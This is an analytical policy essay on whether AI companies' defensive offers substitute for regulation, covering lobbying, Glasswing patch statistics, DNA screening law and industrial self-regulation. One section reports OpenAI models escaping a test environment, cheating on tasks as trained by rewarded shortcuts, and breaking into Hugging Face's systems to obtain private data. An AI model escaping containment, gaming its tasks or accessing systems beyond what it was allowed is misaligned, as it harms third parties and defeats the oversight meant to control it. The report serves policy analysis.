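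Thirteen days after the letter, OpenAI accepted much of this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that AI that speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting at the few well-resourced labs building the most capable models. A company whose model broke into another organisation's systems would have to notify that organisation promptly. Lehane also wanted the labs to start agreeing on their own standards immediately, to supplement the federal rules rather than replace them.

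It is less clear how much this committed OpenAI to. Lehane endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature. Three mainly regulate others: one sets up a process for approving independent assessors of AI risk, another regulates AI auditors, and a third requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The DNA bill makes a defensive measure compulsory, so OpenAI was no longer treating defence as purely voluntary, though the requirement would apply to another industry. The fourth bill, which requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children and teenagers, is the most likely to bind OpenAI itself.

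Lehane also lists state laws on frontier models that OpenAI had supported earlier, in California, New York and Illinois, and these do apply to companies like OpenAI. OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the four new bills, and Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI may also have expected a law anyway and wanted to influence it, since Lehane notes that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress.

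### Campaign money and lobbying

Political spending is a useful check on public statements. Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter rules. They disagree mainly about federal preemption of state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

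Leading the Future's funding complicates OpenAI's position. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* lists Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the network's backers. The network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost by 39% to 35%. OpenAI counts New York's law among those it has supported, yet its president helped fund a campaign against the law's author. Brockman gave the money personally, and the two positions don't necessarily conflict, since someone can accept one state's law and still want a single national standard. But a legislator considering a similar law would probably give more weight to the $8 million than to OpenAI's endorsement.

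OpenAI's staff seem to have noticed the tension. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but dropped the second donation after many employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

Anthropic funded the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that none of it was spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First says it spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These figures undermine the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, makes in POGO's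 *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. But Meta separately set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. If those officials oppose strict rules, the total clearly favours less regulation.

Neither network gained much certainty from its spending. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats, and some of the winners have since called for AI rules. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten won. Opponents of regulation also need less success than its supporters, because either house of Congress or the president can block a bill.

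Lobbying is harder to interpret because filings list the subjects a company discussed with officials, but not whether it supported or opposed a bill. The figures below therefore make sense only alongside each company's public position. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Among the company figures below, Meta's comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), Google's from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, and the rest from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

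| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Position on binding rules for AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.9 million | Signed the voluntary White House Accord, like the other four |
| Google | Regularly more than $3 million a quarter | Its AI chief proposed reviews that start as voluntary and could become mandatory |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Signed the accord |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Wants a federal agency that can block a model's release |
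| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Wants mandatory rules for the largest labs |

(Nvidia counts its lobbying under tax law, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying statute, so the figures are not exactly comparable.)

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI labs that asked most clearly for binding rules, spent less on lobbying than Meta, although both set company records. Among other subjects, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, while Anthropic lobbied on export controls, children's online safety and electricity costs for data centres.

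### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia

Anthropic has offered defensive measures at least as actively as OpenAI, starting with Project Glasswing, and it signed the August letter. It has also gone furthest in asking for legal limits on itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's proposal in the summer of 2026 for an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block a release. In November he added independent audits, government evaluators inside the labs and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next. Amodei made the free-rider argument for a law that would also bind Anthropic, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a reprint of an Axios article).

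But Anthropic doesn't want governments to write all the safety rules. In early September, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, pressed for industry-led safety standards in Europe alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a similar arrangement for the US, in which an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision would review models before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first, and companies would have a legal duty only if the government later made them mandatory. Google is thus more willing to accept that binding rules may come later than to accept them now.

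There is less evidence about Meta and Nvidia, but neither company's record shows it trading defensive help for weaker rules. Both joined the White House Accord of 29 September, which promises internal controls, supervision by company boards and outside audits, and which President Trump called "morally binding". Meta's political spending suggests that it prefers lighter rules, and it seems to oppose regulation in the ordinary way, through elections. Nvidia sells chips, so most rules on frontier models would bind its customers first. It lobbies on export controls, which determine where it can sell.

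### The case for letting industry lead

Support for putting industry and defence first also comes from outside the AI companies. Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues for it on the grounds that industry can act faster than government. *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (Tews, 2026) uses Project Glasswing as its main example. Partners in the programme first asked for strict confidentiality because they feared that publishing flaws found by AI would show attackers what to target. By May, Anthropic had decided that secrecy was now the greater danger and let partners share their findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. Tews believes that a federal agency running the same programme would not have finished drafting its comments by the time the comment period closed.

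In Tews's scheme, companies find out what works and the government continuously receives their findings. The government then turns the best practices into standards, sets minimum requirements to prevent the worst outcomes, and makes sure that the leading companies still face competition. So even this case for industry leadership allows some mandated safeguards.

Speed is an advantage, but governments can move fast too, as the US government did in June with the patching directive and the export controls on Anthropic. The controls partly support Tews, because acting that fast produced a very crude rule. A company that can loosen a rule in weeks can also drop one in weeks. That matters more for a safeguard on its own model than for advice on sharing information about flaws.

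Officials in the Trump administration have their own reason for waiting. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security said the greatest risk was losing leadership in AI, because other countries would then define the future. He also wanted enough guardrails to avoid "immense danger". According to Cybersecurity Dive's account of the event, the administration doesn't want to regulate what frontier models can do and is focusing on resilience. One new programme prepares the operators of essential services to keep working offline after an attack. The government's approach is closer to defence in place of regulation than anything OpenAI has proposed.

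David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told CBS in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he leaves safety to the developers. He had earlier predicted that a testing body like the one Hassabis proposed would make models queue for approval like drivers at a licensing office, and that China would win as a result. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks, quotes these remarks. The delay would depend on how many models need a test and how long each test takes, and neither figure is known because no such body exists.

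### Interests and binding duties

A company's interest in a proposal is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it wrong. People with no AI products to sell also favour defensive measures, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Companies that ask for regulation face much the same suspicion as companies that propose defensive measures. When Amodei published the November proposals, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses with many small custom models can't.

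Andreessen had made a general version of this charge in 2023, using the example of Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers made money from it. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest US banks grew larger. But Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he also stands to gain if there are no new rules. If self-interest were enough to reject a proposal, policymakers would have to reject both the offers of defence that Public Citizen criticises and the calls for regulation that Sacks criticises, along with any worthwhile proposal from a company.

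A more useful test is whether the company also accepts binding duties on itself. If it resists every such duty, it is probably offering defences in place of regulation, whatever it says. The evidence that it accepts binding duties is better when it supports a particular bill while legislators are still deciding, and when its spending supports the same position.

By this test, Andreessen's proposal is clearly a substitute for regulation. OpenAI's offers looked like one until September, mostly because OpenAI hadn't mentioned any duties for itself, but the statement of 9 September changed that. OpenAI's late endorsements and Brockman's donations are reasons to wait and see what the company does when Congress considers a specific bill. Anthropic passes more clearly because it has asked for a power that the government could use against Anthropic's own models.

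The test can't show whether a proposal is good policy, because a firm might sincerely resist a badly designed duty, or welcome one that hurts its rivals more. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is still worth checking against the text of any bill. Lehane's answer is to apply the rules only to a handful of frontier labs, which would spare startups and most open-weight models. But as Axios notes in its reply to Sacks, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter. Exempting more models to avoid regulatory capture would make the public rely more on defensive measures against them.

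## What can defensive measures protect against, and what can they not?

Defensive measures work best against outside attackers who exploit weaknesses that defenders can find and fix in time. They work less well when possible victims are short of money or staff, and they do little to keep an AI company's own model under control. Defenders also need to act quickly, because a capability that only one or two companies have today tends to reach open-weight models within months.

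### The case for resilience

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put resilience ahead of restrictions on AI companies. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI justifies "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell because, unlike with earlier technologies, even its developers can't predict which dangerous abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that people will misuse AI but disagree about the remedy.

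They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the better its justification needs to be. By this definition, the export controls that shut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 were fairly extraordinary. The controls were issued by order, burdened the developer rather than any hacker, and followed a reported weakness rather than an attack.

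Their main objection to keeping dangerous models out of circulation is that it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons have a physical one, enriched uranium, yet controlling them has still taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent material. The techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To enforce a ban, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps license every release and limit where researchers can work. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train a model, the ban could fail suddenly, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.

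The essay also cites earlier restrictions that governments abandoned or narrowed. US officials once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised all bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

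Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but governments didn't restrict access to computers in response. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

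The comparison with fuzzers is weaker than it seems, because a fuzzer only finds a crash and a skilled person then has to work out how to turn it into an attack, whereas current AI models can do both. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the earlier transition was painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. The history shows that societies can survive a bad period in cybersecurity while they build defences, but it is much less reassuring about irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic.

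Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience takes deliberate effort. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who find flaws outside technology companies' products. The government would have to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies and build early warning systems. They concede that the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well, and suspect that this makes restrictions look attractive, since a president can impose them alone and the companies that create the risk bear the cost.

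They also accept some modest measures aimed at developers. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, and that reasonable people can disagree about export controls on chips. Their argument therefore supports the claim that a permanent ban would fail much better than it supports the claim that developers need no duties at all.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wants to put defence first, though he is more worried about AI itself. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. His examples include secure software, better ways to check information, and cleaner indoor air. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to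 decide who is trustworthy. Filtered air, for example, protects people from both ordinary flu and an engineered virus.

Buterin doesn't think this is enough if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. His January 2025 follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later*, considers what else governments could do, starting with liability, a legal duty to pay for harm. He sees a good case for making users liable, since they decide what an AI system does, but many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. This would give almost everyone who runs a computer network a legal reason to secure it. But it would also compel possible victims to defend themselves, which would be harsh on hospitals that can't afford to.

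If liability proved too weak, Buterin would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large-scale AI hardware would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would apply to every machine or to none, so no country or company could exempt itself. This goes well beyond most of what Kapoor and Narayanan call extraordinary. Buterin, who coined the term "defensive accelerationism", therefore sees defence as the first thing to try but keeps drastic limits on AI in reserve.

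### From a flaw to an installed patch

Cybersecurity has the best data on how quickly defences can improve. Several groups have to act on a flaw before anyone is safer. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an AI model first flags a possible flaw in open-source code. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The maintainers check the report, write a patch and release it. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch. They usually have about 45 days to do this before the details of the flaw become public, if the maintainers released the patch within the 90-day limit.

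A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how many flaws are at each stage. It covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own products.

| Stage | Number up to 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
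| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patches that users have installed | No figure |

(The stages don't nest neatly. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for everything.)

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. This figure somewhat understates their progress, since roughly half of the reports seem to have gone out after the start of September, leaving less time to fix those flaws. But recent reports also explained some of the gap in May, and this explanation gets weaker as the older reports age.

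Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Businesses patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of using a security tool that Anthropic offered them. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses not having to go through volunteers. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes in the first 11 months of 2026, an average of more than 460 a month, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Open-source projects are short of people to check and fix code, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes that shortage worse. Anthropic says it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

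Outsiders also dispute how useful the findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Anthropic's model, Claude, and the software's maintainers rated the severity of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, so he isn't neutral, but the ratings come from Anthropic's public ledger.

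Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on Garrity's second look, in November. Of 7,349 entries in the ledger, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. He counted only 217 fixes, about a third of the dashboard's figure. He had found a similar mismatch in September. He also questioned the dashboard's claim that 94% of reviewed findings are real. That percentage is less impressive than it sounds because it includes flaws others had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

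Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 of them. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as security flaws, all of low severity. One well-kept project can't represent hundreds of others, but all 34 reports took time to review, including those that weren't security flaws.

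The number of patches installed is also a poor measure of how many attacks they prevent. Researchers catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws in 2026, but only about 200 of them were on CISA's list of flaws that hackers are known to exploit. A hospital that quickly fixes the few flaws attackers will use could be safer than one that fixes thousands in no particular order, though hospitals can't be sure in advance which flaws those are.

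Releasing a patch can help attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in October 2026 in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, analyzed security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Outside of tests, at least one hacking operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into an attack, according to a Google finding relayed in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The time between a patch's release and its installation has therefore become more dangerous, and Anthropic's dashboard has no figure for that stage.

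Installing fixes can also be laborious. In November, researchers disclosed a flaw in the basic software that runs Java programs. Organisations have to replace that software everywhere they use it, and the usual scanning tools won't find every copy, according to Hackaday.

Patches also can't stop an attack on a flaw that the defenders don't know about. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited such a flaw in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before there was a fix. In these cases, general precautions matter more, such as safer default settings and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder.

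Mozilla's Bobby Holley is optimistic about the long run. Attackers have always been able to spend months looking for one flaw that defenders missed. In remarks quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Holley argues that this advantage shrinks if AI makes every flaw easy to find, since defenders can then find them too. This is plausible for Firefox, where one organisation controls the code and can send updates to its users, but less so for a hospital with old equipment, where a known flaw may go unfixed for years for lack of time or money.

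### Why delay and defence help each other

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get similar models, so it matters how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well on general ability as a closed model released 93 days earlier. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

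These figures broadly support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions create a delay of months rather than years. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and warns that the risk from a dangerous open-weight model is irreversible. If a lag of six to seven months applies to Mythos Preview, which dates from April, that time ran out in October or November, when maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

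A simple calculation shows how much a few extra months help defenders. Suppose a dangerous capability threatens many computer systems, and each month defenders fix the same share r of the systems still exposed. After t months, the share that remains exposed is (1 − r)^t.

| Share fixed each month | Still exposed after four months | Still exposed after eight months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 81% | 66% |
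| 20% | 41% | 17% |

Extending the window from four months to eight protects another 24% of all systems if defenders work at the faster pace, but only 15% at the slower one. Going from the slow pace to the fast one protects about 40% more systems in a four-month window and about 50% more in an eight-month window. At these speeds, delay and defence make each other more valuable, so people who want to restrict access to a new model and people who want to spend money on defences have more in common than you would think from their arguments.

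This stops being true if defenders are very fast. If they fix 60% of the remaining exposed systems each month, less than 3% would still be exposed after four months, so a longer delay would add almost no protection. And if nobody fixes anything, a delay only postpones the attacks.

The calculation also overstates defenders' progress, because some systems can't be patched. If these make up 15% of the total and defenders fix 20% of the other exposed systems each month, half of all systems are still exposed after four months and 29% after eight.

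A restriction can also slow defenders, since they need good models to find and fix flaws. Suppose that limiting access extends the window from four months to eight but cuts the pace of repair from 20% of the remaining exposed systems a month to 10%. Then 43% of systems are still exposed when the window closes, compared with 41% with no restriction. The developer Simon Willison argues that unequal access to models is already making software harder to secure. So delay helps only if the defenders who matter most can use the model in the meantime, and about 50 partners is a small share of them.

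### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, besides information, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. A government can make these harder to get without restricting AI models. One such measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a company the genetic sequence they want, and before shipping the DNA, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is.

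Screening DNA orders protects people whether the attacker's instructions came from an AI model or a textbook. But it works because a fairly small number of companies make most of the DNA, so it relies on a chokepoint, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan dislike about restrictions on AI. The chokepoint is also getting weaker, because laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site.

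Much of the industry has screened orders voluntarily since 2009, when leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, but an attacker could order from a company outside it. Screening also costs money and can delay an order, so a company that skips it may be able to undercut its competitors. This is the free-rider problem again, and here a single careless supplier may be enough to defeat the scheme.

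Companies that screen DNA orders can still miss dangerous ones, so their screening needs regular updates. In a test the FBI knew about, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and it reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After the software's developers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

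California has tried several times to make the voluntary practice a legal duty. In 2021 its legislature passed AB 70, which would have required suppliers to join the consortium or show the state that their screening was at least as good. The governor vetoed it that October, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB70*. A much milder 2022 law required one of the state's two public university systems to develop guidance on buying from suppliers that guard against misuse, and asked the other to do so, according to the University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products*.

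The third attempt succeeded when the governor signed AB 1864, one of the bills that OpenAI had endorsed, on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), bars anyone from making synthetic DNA in California, or selling it to a customer there, without following the screening framework that the federal government issued in 2024. The same rule applies to benchtop machines. The framework was guidance, but a single clause in the statute requires companies to do everything the framework says they "should" do, while anything "encouraged" remains optional. Companies must also declare publicly that they comply. The attorney general can sue violators for up to $5,000 a day.

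Biocom California, a life-sciences trade group, objected that an earlier version of the law gave sweeping powers to a state health department that lacked the necessary expertise, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final text gives the department no role, but its maximum penalty is higher than the $1,000 in the version that the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) analysed in June.

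Judged by the four elements from the RAND study, AB 1864 has detailed requirements and a real penalty but weak verification. Companies certify their own compliance, and the law provides for no inspections or test orders, although Esvelt's experiment shows why those would be useful. The law also recognizes only the 2024 version of the framework. This prevents a later federal government from weakening California's rule, but the state legislature will have to pass an amendment whenever the science advances. Provisions that the framework delays until October 2026 or later don't apply in California before October 2027.

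A California law can't reach a company abroad that sells to customers outside the state. But it removes much of the advantage of skipping the checks for suppliers that want to sell there, and a supplier that has to screen its California orders may find it simplest to screen them all.

### Who pays, and who falls behind

Kapoor and Narayanan see resilience as having the advantage of imposing no costs on AI companies, but somebody still has to pay, often the potential victim. In November 2026 the security company SonicWall urged customers still using one of its older generations of firewalls to replace them immediately. A bank can do that in a week or two, but a school district may have to wait for next year's budget. Volunteers also give up their time, as Stenberg did.

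The institutions with the least money and staff are therefore likely to be the last to improve their defenses, and many of them provide essential services. Public funding can help them, but it doesn't give developers any more reason to prevent attacks.

Some victims couldn't have protected themselves by patching their own systems. In November, an attacker got into Optimizely, a company whose code runs on its customers' websites, and used that access to plant malicious software on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and Zoom. The flaw was in Optimizely's product, so only Optimizely could fix it.

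### When the attacker is the developer's own model

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, with no criminal involved. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned down, and the models searched for the answers to the test. They got into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

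Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had told it where the attack came from. Its staff had already begun reconstructing the events with open-source AI models when OpenAI made contact, according to OpenAI's first statement (2026). Without this defensive work, the damage could have been much worse. But Hugging Face could only limit the damage from an attack that had already happened, and the attacking models had used some flaws that nobody knew about, so there was no patch to install for them.

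OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to causes inside the company, partly training that had rewarded models for cheating on their tasks and partly test problems that no model had solved but that the models kept trying to solve. Detection was also slow. One internal team had seen models getting onto the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July could not see the danger clearly from that team's observations. OpenAI did not link the attack to its models until 20 July.

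OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It responded mostly with developer safeguards, including better isolation for tests, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning. It also said it would slow the development of new capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. Hospitals, software maintainers and DNA companies could not have taken any of these steps for OpenAI.

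## Why did self-regulation work better in nuclear power than in chemicals?

After the Bhopal chemical leak of 1984, chemical companies adopted a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. The best available studies suggest that its members cut pollution no faster than other firms and may have polluted more. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear utilities set up their own self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their plants became much more reliable and probably safer. INPO inspected plants thoroughly, a bad result cost the plant's owner money, and a government regulator could close the plant. Responsible Care had nothing comparable in its first decade. However, it is difficult to show that INPO caused the improvement.

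### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that people didn't distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched its version of Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

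Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

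Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. In the 1990s members could volunteer for a review by their peers, and more than 60% did, according to Quality Digest. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by 2000, partly because competition law limits joint punishment.

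### Did members pollute less?

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using the toxic-release reports that US law requires, for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. It weighted chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

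Firms that polluted more than others of similar size in the same line of business were more likely to be members. A scheme for improving firms ought to attract some that need to improve, so this alone doesn't count against it. It matters more whether members then improved faster than other firms.

Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996 in a comparison that adjusted for size and other observable differences. The result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method, a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so removes any lasting difference between firms. Such a model can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there weren't many of them. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its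 members' improvement, but they are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

They also compared the years after the launch with the three years before it. Non-members began to cut their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. This difference was significant even with fixed effects. But three years is a short baseline, and those were the first years of toxic-release reporting, when the figures may have been less reliable. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the full period.

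### Dealing with firms that choose to join

Firms choose whether to join a scheme, which weakens all of these comparisons. The scheme will look worse than it is if firms with hard-to-fix pollution problems join to get help, and better than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains how to separate the effect of Responsible Care from firms' reasons for joining it. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the scheme now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. But membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. The pressure in New Jersey therefore makes the Louisiana plant more likely to be in the scheme without directly changing how much it pollutes. Economists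 call a factor like this an instrument, and they can estimate the scheme's effect by using only the part of membership that instruments explain.

This method can't work for a firm with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used factors such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

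Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically comparable plants of non-members. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the estimated effect of membership equals about four years of lost progress.

The size of that estimate depends on the instruments. If Dow paid for the New Jersey clean-up by neglecting its Louisiana plant, or moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, that plant would pollute more for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't spread to a firm's other plants, and their statistical tests of the instruments can't rule out every such link. It is safer to conclude that neither of two studies, using different methods, found a reduction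 in pollution.

King and Lenox suggest that membership could make a firm pollute more because a shared code can hide the differences between firms. Without the code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once every member can point to the same code, a careless firm looks much like a careful one and feels less pressure to improve. After an accident, a firm can also cite its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

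The programme does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, but less once the industry had set up its new institution. King and Lenox had already explained how this could happen without any fall in pollution. Fishermen who overfish ruin their own catch, so a scheme that protects their income has to protect the fish. Chemical companies instead shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think.

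### A better result on accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a fall of 69%.

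Their explanation is that improving safety is more often profitable than cutting pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and a plant can become safer when senior managers give safety more attention, partly because workers want to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and since the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals in question, a firm might get no return on that spending. On this account, a voluntary code can remind managers to do what is already in the firm's interest, but it is much less able to make them do anything else.

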